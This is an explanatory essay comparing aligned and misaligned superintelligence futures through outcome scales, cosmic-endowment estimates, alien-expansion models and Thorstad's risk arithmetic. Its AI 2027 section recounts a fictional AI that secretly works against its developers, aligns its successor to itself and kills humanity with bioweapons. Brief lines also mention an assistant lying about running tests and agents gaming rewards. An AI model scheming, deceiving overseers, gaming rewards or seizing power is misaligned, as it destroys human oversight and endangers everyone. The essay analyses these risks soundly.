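# What is at stake between aligned and misaligned superintelligence

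## What outcomes do alignment writers distinguish?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Part of the field grew out of the worry that people might one day build machines much more capable than themselves, and that those machines' goals would then determine what happens on Earth and eventually far beyond it. Writers who share this worry compare whole futures, some of them billions of years long, and several of the terms they use to do so have more than one meaning.

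### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all intellectual tasks. Such a system would outdo the best mathematicians, engineers, generals and negotiators at their own work, not just beat every grandmaster at chess. Writers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. No one knows how far beyond AGI superintelligence would be, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

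An AI is aligned in the narrow sense if it tries to do what its developers or users intend, and in the broad sense if it pursues what people would ideally want after reflection. Suppose a company tells its superintelligence to win every market it enters, and the system sincerely tries. It is aligned in the narrow sense, but not in the broad sense if the result is a permanent monopoly that nearly everyone would reject on reflection. Commercial training mostly aims at the narrow sense, since it is easier to show a model a good email than a just society. Even the narrow sense may be hard to apply to a superintelligence. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people, the ants in his comparison, would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

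A *misaligned takeover* happens when AI systems whose goals conflict with human intentions seize effectively all power. A coding assistant that lies about having run its tests is misaligned, but it has not seized power. The term applies once misaligned systems run the armies, factories and laboratories and nobody can take back control.

An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A world government that kept order with superintelligent police, forbade any change to its doctrines, and lasted as long as the stars would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Billions of people might live under it without anyone dying early, but most of what humanity could have become would be lost. Writers call such a state *lock-in*, meaning that values, institutions or shares of power have become effectively permanent. *Astronomical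 Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) used an older wording, which covered outcomes that annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. But a machine that killed everyone and went on to settle the galaxy would itself be intelligent life originating on Earth. On that wording, the death of every human being is not enough by itself to count as an existential catastrophe, and one also has to show that the machine's future is worth much less than the one it replaced.

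The potential is so large because of the *cosmic endowment*, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. A *near-best future* achieves most of the value feasible with those resources. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, a civilisation might run trillions of simulated minds in misery because doing so is useful.

To compare gambles over such futures, writers use *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a future worth 100, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives these values a scale by defining future X as twice as good as future Y if an even gamble between X and extinction within a few hundred years is exactly as good as Y for certain. This definition sets the value of extinction at zero. On this scale,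 anyone who would rather keep a decent future than take an even gamble between paradise and extinction values paradise less than twice as much as the decent future.

The multiplication needs probabilities, which people may lack under *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which they cannot know or agree on the probabilities, the possible outcomes or how to value them. A casino knows the odds at roulette, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the chance that a superintelligence would be conscious. Two people who agreed on that chance could still disagree about how much its consciousness mattered.

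### How the cosmic framing entered the field

The practice of judging AI by its effect on humanity's future in space goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper, although AI was not its main subject. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling space forgoes an enormous number of potential lives, but argued that safety should come before speed because a civilisation that destroys itself will never settle space. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, which he had set out in 2002, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. His case for putting safety first rests on the *impersonal view*, on which possible future people count as much as people who already exist. On the *person-affecting view*, which considers the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, he thought speed and safety had to be traded off. Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what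 is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was asking which goals a very powerful machine ought to have. His 2004 answer, coherent extrapolated volition, was roughly whatever humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, with every person weighted equally at the start. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) joined the two lines of thought by arguing that the arrival of machine superintelligence could decide what becomes of the cosmic endowment, and that humanity could lose it if the machine had the wrong goals.

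Later writers kept the cosmic scale but shifted the question from when a civilisation spreads to what directs it. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, the phrase first meant the value lost when expansion is delayed, and authors later used it for the value lost when expansion fails or goes wrong. The argument reached a wide public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Haggstrom's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* sets the book beside the warnings of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Others began to worry about futures in which nobody takes over. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* likens a mostly-great future to an island that an expedition has to find, since a civilisation can survive and still miss such a future. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the two factors Surviving and Flourishing.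 By October 2026 the framing had reached the study of international relations, where Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence might end with one state dominating the others, or with an AI dominating them all.

### The seven-point scale

In 2022, Soares and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, published the most explicit sorting of these futures in an essay arguing that superintelligence is necessary for the best futures but far from sufficient. Bensinger devised the categories and Soares estimated their probabilities. The categories rate futures by what happens to everything humanity could reach before meeting the cosmic horizon or the defended border of an alien civilisation, which is close to what other writers call the cosmic endowment.

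1. **Strong Utopia.** The future realises at least 95% of its potential value.
2. **Weak Utopia.** The future loses more than 5% of that value, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run splendid, merely human civilisations. People there have more guardrails and more satisfying lives than people do now, and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
3. **Pretty Good.** Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the same space with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person of about 2022.
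4. **Conscious Meh.** Worse than Pretty Good and no worse than an empty universe, with a great deal of conscious experience in it.
5. **Unconscious Meh.** The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience. The stock example is a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles, or "paperclips".
6. **Weak Dystopia.** Worse than an empty universe, but short of the last category.
7. **Strong Dystopia.** About as bad as physics permits.

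Forethought sets a high bar for a near-best future. It must have at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, which Forethought defines as what humanity would achieve if things went at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. Soares and Bensinger leave "potential value" undefined, and when a reader asked whose values to use, Bensinger replied that the reader should use his own. Two people can therefore classify the same future differently even if they agree on all the facts about it.

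The categories also cover very unequal ranges of value. A universe full of contented people like those of 2022 gets only the third label, Pretty Good, because Soares thinks the best futures would contain minds that realise human ideals much better than human brains do. If they would do so a thousand times better, Pretty Good begins at 0.1 per cent of the value that was possible.

Soares then estimated how four scenarios would turn out, writing ASI for artificial superintelligence.

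| Scenario | What it supposes | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-boosted humans | People solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want | Effectively all the weight on Strong Utopia: about 100% |
| Unboosted humans | Humanity somehow never develops superintelligence or radically enhanced minds | 4:1 that aliens or an alien-built AI eventually overpower humanity: 50% evolved aliens, 30% misaligned alien-built AI, 20% humans keep control |
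| ASI-boosted aliens | A random alien species that solved its own alignment problem takes over the reachable universe | Likely far better than misaligned AI; plausibly far worse than what unaided humans would do |
| Misaligned AI | People deploy a superintelligence that is not aimed at what they would ideally want | 1:9 between Conscious Meh and Unconscious Meh: 10% and 90% |

Soares called the numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", but published them because he thought an unstable number was more informative than the word "likely". The second row depends on an argument about aliens. Humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which Soares takes as weak-to-moderate evidence that intelligent life evolves readily and that expansionist species will in time claim everything, so that latecomers never get started. A humanity without superintelligence would then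 eventually meet one of those species and lose. To divide the probability between living aliens and their runaway machines, he makes what he calls a wild guess that a third of advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If an alien-built AI is as poor a steward as a human-built one, the runaway-machine branch alone adds 27% to the probability of Unconscious Meh (nine tenths of 30%).

The bottom row, for misaligned AI, matters most for later arguments, but its expected value is sensitive to probabilities that the table rounds to zero. If Strong Utopia is worth 100, Conscious Meh 1 and Unconscious Meh 0, the expected value is 0.1 for misaligned AI and 100 for aligned AI. But Soares uses "~0" for any probability above zero and below 0.5%. If Strong Dystopia has a probability of 0.4% and a value of −100, and the remaining 99.6% is shared in the old proportions, the expected value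 of misaligned AI falls to about −0.3. The gap between the two rows barely changes, so the case for alignment is much the same, but we can't tell from the rounded figures whether a misaligned future is better or worse than an empty one.

### Is the top row true by definition?

Readers noticed at once that the first row is nearly trivial, because if people have solved all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, the result is about as good as it can be. One reader complained that the question amounted to asking how likely a good outcome is given a machine that makes good outcomes. Bensinger largely agreed. He expected most people to accept the row, and expected those who did not to be using words such as "ideally" or "good" differently. He kept it as a baseline because such differences might matter in the other rows. He thought people would disagree about substance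 on the bottom row, since they can all call every misaligned AI bad and still hold very different views about how bad.

That is a fair defence of the row as a baseline, but definitions also affect the results at the bottom of the table. Bensinger would class an AI that did what people wanted without any effort on their part as "aligned by default" rather than misaligned, so lucky accidents never raise the misaligned row's average. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will probably turn out kind on its own can therefore accept Soares's 90% and still deny that the misaligned row describes the likely future.

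The larger gap is in the middle of the table, which has no row for a narrowly aligned superintelligence controlled by a company or a government. The first row describes alignment in the broad sense, but AI companies are trying to build something closer to the narrow sense. One commenter ran into this problem when estimating his own odds. He could imagine several groups, each with an AI that followed instructions, pursuing their short-term incentives into a shared disaster, so he roughly halved his estimate of the chance of a good outcome.

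### The two endings of *AI 2027*

That missing case is one of the two futures in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. They distinguished the futures by what happens in them rather than by how good they are, and said they aimed for predictive accuracy and did not recommend either ending. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain comes to suspect in 2027 that its research system, Agent-4, is working against it. An oversight committee has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival catches up, and the two endings diverge at that decision.

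In the race ending, the company presses on. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is secretly loyal to Agent-4, and by mid-2028 it is far beyond human experts in every field. It runs much of the economy and persuades the American military to let it build weapons against China, while China's AI makes the same case to its own government. In 2029 the two systems broker a peace, and both countries agree to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Everyone believes it is designed to want both nations to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems. It waits because waiting makes success more certain, and alignment looks solved to most people. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone within hours. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035 rings of satellites circle the sun, and Earth has laboratories, data centres and engineered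 creatures that *AI 2027* describes as being to humans what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in imitation offices and approve of everything they read.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to pause and investigate. Staff cut off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, then question copies separately and catch them contradicting one another. After learning that Agent-4 meant to align the next system to itself, they shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can read its reasoning. The president merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, and the engineers eventually work out how to give an AI the goals that the committee chooses. One of the scenario's writers told Lawfare that nobody controls the AIs in the first ending, while in the second a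 group of chief executives and officials, including the president, controls them and so ends up in control generally.

Few readers see the two endings of *AI 2027* as simply one bad and one good. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize them as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending, in which humans go extinct, the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. Kokotajlo's team has since described the outcome it wants in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to solve alignment and spread power widely. The team gives something like that plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

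### Four questions inside one scale

The two endings are hard to place on the seven-point scale because each label combines answers to four questions: who holds power, whether humans survive, how resources are used, and whether the resulting minds are conscious. The table covers the two endings, the paperclip future, and a superintelligence that uses a tiny share of resources to keep humanity alive and comfortable and nearly all the rest for its own ends.

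| Future | Who holds power | Do humans survive? | What are the resources for? | Are the new minds conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | Consensus-1 | No, apart from stored brain scans | Research, expansion and the AI's other drives | Unsettled |
| Slowdown ending | A small committee with obedient AI | Yes | Whatever the committee decides | Unsettled |
| Comfortable disempowerment | The AI | Yes | A sliver for humans, the rest for the AI's goals | Depends on the goals |
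| Paperclips | The AI, or nobody in any useful sense | No | Squiggles | No |

How much power humans keep does not determine how good the outcome is. Soares thinks it quite plausible that a broadly aligned superintelligence would put up some guardrails and then hand many of the choices about the future back to people, so humans could have a great deal of say in a Strong Utopia or very little. In the slowdown ending, humans stay in charge, but the outcome could still fall anywhere on the scale, depending on what the committee turns out to want and whether anyone can ever remove it.

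Survival is an even poorer guide to how an outcome is rated. Under comfortable disempowerment, everyone alive today might do better than they could have hoped, and a person-affecting view could rank that future close to the top. Judged by the use of the cosmic endowment, it may barely differ from human extinction. People who ask whether AI will "kill us all" and people who ask whether it will waste the universe can therefore disagree completely about whether this future is a catastrophe.

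Observation alone could not settle whether a future contains consciousness. Two galaxies full of busy machines might look the same through a telescope even if only one contained conscious experience. Soares and Bensinger put these cases in separate "Meh" categories, but both categories cover the same range of value, from an empty universe up to the edge of "Pretty Good." Moving a future from one category to the other does not by itself make it better on their scale. That would require a further view about what kinds of experience the machines are having.

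## How large is the future that could be won or lost?

The seven-point scale rates futures as shares of what was possible, but it doesn't measure how much was possible. Bostrom estimated that amount in "Astronomical Waste" by counting the lives that a settled region of space could support.

### Bostrom's count of lives

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and put its number of stars at about 10¹³. He then borrowed an estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star, built with advanced molecular nanotechnology, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, and he thought that simulating convincing surroundings for it would add little. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

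10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds.

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He gave a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If the average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them at a time, and each second of delay would still prevent more than 10 trillion lives.

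Only the number of stars comes from astronomy. The 10⁴² operations per second is an engineering projection, though known physics seems to allow it. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature, and at room temperature the sun's output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Each operation could therefore erase 100,000 bits without exceeding the sun's output (this calculation is an illustration, not Bostrom's own check). The 10¹⁷ is a guess about brains. The idea that a simulated brain would have experiences at all is a philosophical guess that better hardware wouldn't settle. The 10 billion people per star is a supposition, not far from the number of people on Earth now. The two totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and since both use the same number of stars, the whole difference comes from the guesses.

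Bostrom said that the exact numbers didn't matter, only that they were huge. But a huge number of lives amounts to a huge amount of value only under further assumptions: that the lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy, and that it doesn't matter when people live. He thought the conclusion would hold even if these assumptions were weakened somewhat. Someone who values diversity might see diminishing returns from adding more people and still agree, provided that a significant part of value keeps growing as people are added. Someone who thinks value levels off after the first few hundred billion happy lives would not agree, because on that view nearly all the stars would add little value.

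### From a supercluster to the reachable universe

The supercluster is a tiny part of what a civilisation might reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the size of the "affectable universe", the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving now will never reach galaxies currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These galaxies make up less than 5% of those that telescopes can observe.

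A round figure from the middle of that range, 10²² star systems, is a billion times Bostrom's figure. With his other inputs unchanged, that many systems could support 10³² biological people at a time, or 10⁴⁷ digital minds.

These are upper limits, because spacecraft travel more slowly than light. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the speed, so Ord calculates that ships limited to a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that self-copying probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. These counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies and assume that the probes coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, though Ord points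 out that a ship could stop along the way and accelerate again. The estimated number of reachable galaxies is about 170 times higher for light-speed travel than for coasting probes launched at half that speed.

In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg try to show that settling every reachable galaxy would take little energy and time by cosmic standards. In their scenario, machines dismantle Mercury over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The swarm then powers launchers that fire at least two probes at each galaxy, each carrying a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself and then an industrial base from local rock. The most energy-intensive version uses about six hours of the swarm's power, or 11,400 years of it if the device weighs 500 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will eventually copy anything that nature does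 and automate any task that people can perform. Those are large assumptions, but a superintelligence would make both much more plausible.

It is less clear how much a civilisation could do with the matter it reached. Ord notes that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. His distances also hold only if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If it weakened enough, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited, and if it strengthened, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. Measurements are consistent with constant dark energy but don't yet rule out the alternatives.

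### What a year of delay costs

About three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters, and it is only about one part in five billion per year. Waiting a million years would mean losing 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually do in those galaxies, by one part in five billion.

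In 2003 Bostrom was thinking of a different loss, from stars burning with nobody there to use their light. He stated that a single percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. To see where the figure comes from, suppose the resources last a billion years and yield value at a steady rate, and let p be the chance that humanity settles space at all. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/10⁹ of the value. Adding one percentage point to p exactly makes up for the delay when

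(p + 0.01) × (1 − d/10⁹) = p, which gives d = 10⁹ × 0.01/(p + 0.01).

The break-even delay is 10 million years if success was already 99% likely. It can be nearly 20 million years if success was only 50% likely, because the extra percentage point is then a larger share of the total chance of success.

The true exchange rate may favour waiting even more. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use such methods, the starlight it missed would hardly matter, and the main loss from waiting would be the galaxies that recede out of reach. One percentage point would then be worth at least 50 million years of delay.

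All of this assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that pandemics, wars and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and that only an aligned superintelligence would remove them. Each year of waiting then carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, an expected loss 50,000 times as large as the loss from receding galaxies. Reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would justify about ten centuries of waiting, or only one century if the other dangers carried a 1% risk per century. The 10-million-year figure, when cited in favour of a pause, therefore leaves out the main drawback of pausing, which is the risk of extinction from other dangers during the wait.

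*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a recent essay on alignment, replies that almost all the existential risks humanity faces over the next thousand years or so are man-made, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on superintelligence could probably control the others too. This is only partly convincing, because governments might monitor a few hundred large data centres and still miss one small laboratory working on a virus. But even with 1,000 years instead of 10 million, the impersonal view would favour a decade's delay that cut the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. The balance is much closer on the person-affecting view, since many people alive today would die during a long wait.

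### If aliens are out there

All 20 billion galaxies would be available only if no alien civilisation wanted them. Soares thinks the nearest alien civilisation is probably more than 100 million light years away, and he describes what is at stake in building AI as a sphere around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light years. At Ord's density, that sphere would contain about 60,000 galaxies, or about one part in 300,000 of the affectable universe. It would still contain over a thousand times as many stars as Bostrom counted in the Virgo Supercluster, so anyone persuaded by Bostrom's original argument could accept Soares's estimate without changing their mind.

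*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reaches similar numbers from a formal model. The model assumes that advanced life has to get through several very unlikely evolutionary steps. With n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will burn for trillions of years, so under most of the paper's assumptions more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today. This leaves the question of why humans appeared so early.

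Hanson and colleagues' answer resembles Soares's argument that expansionist species leave no room for latecomers. The civilisations they call "grabby" spread fast, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. Their model has three parameters. They use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, the date humanity appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, and the fact that nobody has seen one to estimate how fast they expand. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation's share would equal between 0.0005% and 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

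The fit depends heavily on our seeing no aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. On the face of it, their absence suggests that expanding civilisations are very rare. Hanson and colleagues see a selection effect: if grabby aliens expand at close to light speed, they would already have arrived in most places where people could have seen them coming, leaving no people there to look. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might spread without building anything visible from far away, so seeing no aliens is weaker evidence that there are none. Ord describes how a patient civilisation could do this on purpose, by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone.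 So the region that depends on humanity could be smaller, by an unknown amount, than either Soares or Hanson and colleagues suppose.

Neighbours would also make delay more harmful, because they would keep expanding while humanity waits. For example, if the border were 250 million light years away and both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, each year of delay would move the border about half a light year closer to Earth. The loss would be about six parts in a billion per year, some 30 times Ord's figure for an empty universe. Reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of more than 1.5 million years.

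Aliens also affect how much is lost if humanity fails. If a pandemic killed everyone, aliens would eventually settle the region that people would have settled, and the loss would be the difference between the value people would have got from it and the value the aliens get. A misaligned AI would take the region itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that a superintelligence expanding from Earth would have the same capabilities whatever had become of humanity, so it could hold the same territory. Suppose, again as an illustration, that aliens would get half as much value from the region as people would, and a misaligned AI none. Half of the possible value would then be lost after the pandemic, and all of it after an AI takeover.

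### Thorstad's objection

Hanson and colleagues also find that if quiet civilisations are common enough for even one other to have existed in this galaxy, fewer than one in 10,000 of them become grabby. This is bad news, since perhaps most of them die out first. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on aliens. Many people who think that preventing extinction has astronomical value also think that the risk of extinction is very high, and he argues that the second belief undermines the first.

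His simplest model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity gets the value of the i-th century only if it survives that long, which has probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the whole future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1% it is worth 999 centuries.

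Now suppose we remove this century's risk completely and leave all later risks as they were. Humanity is then certain to survive the century, and the future is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v. At 20% risk the future goes from 4v to 5v, and at 0.1% from 999v to 1,000v. The gain doesn't depend on the level of risk because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save. Removing one trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

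He then tries to rescue the astronomical conclusion by letting each century be more valuable than the last, but this helps little. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when risk is 20% per century, but about 5 million v when it is 0.02%. Space settlement might make value grow with the cube of time, as a civilisation fills an expanding sphere. As an illustration, the same method then gives a gain of about 600v from removing this century's 20% risk altogether. This is still far less than the value of 10²² stars, because at 20% risk per century the chance of lasting even 100 centuries is about one in five billion.

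What does rescue it is a *time of perils*: a period of high risk that ends, with much lower risk afterwards. If the danger lasts for N centuries and the future after it is worth S, then removing this century's risk gains

v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The second term accounts for nearly all of the gain. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century from then on, the safe future is worth 9,999v, and removing this century's risk gains 0.2v + 0.2 × 9,999v, or about 2,000v. The table applies Thorstad's formula to other cases, always with 20% risk per century while the danger lasts.

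| Danger lasts | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 centuries | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 10 centuries | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 centuries | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1v |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it whatever anyone does now, so any safety that would follow is worth almost nothing. The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the risk after that is very low.

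### Would aligned superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a change. Some argue that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds this short on detail and considers greater unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for humanity as a whole, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and China or India would have only about six times as many. Even a twentyfold increase in concern is much too small for the argument to work. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more careful argument. In his model, richer societies get less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more and more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can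 push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

But the argument that matters most to alignment writers is that superintelligence itself could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside in a footnote as too large for the paper.

This view has some merit. The constant-risk model assumes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century, and misaligned takeover doesn't look much like that. If the first superintelligences are aligned and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival, that danger is over. People who think that most of this century's risk comes from AI therefore have a reason to expect risk to fall sharply, even if nobody becomes wiser. A superintelligence might also be very good at spotting engineered viruses or preventing wars.

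The argument is weakest against Thorstad's more general remark that if new technology makes the present dangerous, more of it should make the future worse. Superintelligence would produce new technology faster than ever. For the risk to fall from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000, either defences have to stay ahead of weapons or somebody has to control who gets the weapons. Alignment in the narrow sense guarantees neither, since a dozen rival governments, each with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, could still destroy one another.

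A single authority could prevent that, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that lock-in might happen this century. If so, very long periods of low risk are more plausible than they seem from history. But r in Thorstad's model is the risk of extinction, and a permanent tyranny could bring r close to zero while itself being an existential catastrophe. The reply therefore works only if superintelligence makes the world safe without locking in the wrong things, which is closer to alignment in the broad sense.

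Even an extinction risk of 0.01% per century is too high for a civilisation to reach the cosmic figures. At that rate it would last a million years on average, but travelling to the Virgo cluster of galaxies would take about 50 million years at light speed. If the risk applied to the whole civilisation at once, its chance of surviving that long would be about 2 in 10²². To last a billion years on average, it would need a risk of about one in 10 million per century.

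Settling space could secure humanity's long-term survival in a way that low risk on Earth cannot. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that dealing with one risk after another won't save humanity in the long run without "a real game-changer", but challenges Thorstad over space settlement. Ord compares scattered settlements to a species, which outlives any of its members. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, humanity would have to keep Earth safe only until the probes had left, rather than for a million years. Spreading out protects well against plagues and asteroids, but much less well against a misaligned superintelligence, which could send its own probes after humanity's just as fast.

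The reply might well be wrong, but it can make a large difference even if it is quite unlikely to be right. If there is a 10% chance that the danger ends after this century and risk falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% for ever, then removing this century's risk gains 0.1 × 2,000v + 0.9 × v, or about 200v. If the 10% chance is lowered to 1%, the gain is still about 21v. The gain comes close to Thorstad's answer of roughly v only if one is almost certain that the danger will continue. However, the same arithmetic can give too much weight to tiny probabilities, since a one-in-a-million chance of near-perfect safety could dominate everything else.

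Thorstad's argument is strongest against projects that stop one disaster and leave the world as dangerous as before. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone this century gains at most v. Ending the dangerous period gains far more, because the future is worth 4v at that constant risk but 8,000v if the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one. If aligned superintelligence causes that fall, most of its value lies in the later centuries it makes safe.

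## Would a future run by misaligned AI be worth anything?

A misaligned superintelligence might hold the same galaxies for as long as an aligned one would, so humanity's loss would depend on what it did with them. Soares puts nearly all the probability on his two "Meh" categories. Other writers think a misaligned AI might build something well worth having, and a few think it could rival what people would build.

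### The case for almost nothing

Yudkowsky made the classic case for pessimism in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals. He would accept a galactic civilisation of strange, nonhuman beings with incomprehensible pleasures, and roughly expects one if things go right. But he thinks it will come about only if whatever controls the future has goals that favour it, and that most possible goals don't.

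Each of Yudkowsky's examples describes a mind that lacks one human value but has almost all the others. A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimised experience forever. A mind that wants pleasant feelings, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A mind that doesn't value subjective experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he admits he isn't sure such a mind is possible. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most damage. He adds that people might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just a few such values.

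The usual reason for thinking a superintelligence might not reject endless repetition as pointless is the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung finds some support for the thesis in how engineers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and engineers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could give a system the full range of a superintelligence's abilities.

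An efficient searcher explores only while it expects to find something better. After that, as Yudkowsky says, it will mostly repeat the best option it has found. People, however, want novelty for its own sake, and may want a different dinner tonight even if yesterday's was better. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that boredom isn't just a human quirk, because coast guards and fruit flies search in the same mathematically efficient pattern, and a superintelligence would presumably search even better. That may be right about searching, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want novelty once it had stopped expecting to find something better.

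It is less clear that the repeated experience would be worthless. A utilitarian who cares only about the total amount of happiness might regard a galaxy replaying one perfect experience as close to ideal. The damage from losing one part of value depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten equally important ingredients, and an AI fully secures nine but none of the tenth. If the ingredients add up, the future keeps 90% of its value, but if they multiply, it keeps none. Yudkowsky claims only that losing any one of several ingredients would ruin everything. Consciousness is the most plausible candidate, because on many views the other nine would hardly matter if nobody experienced them.

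### A formal model of fragility

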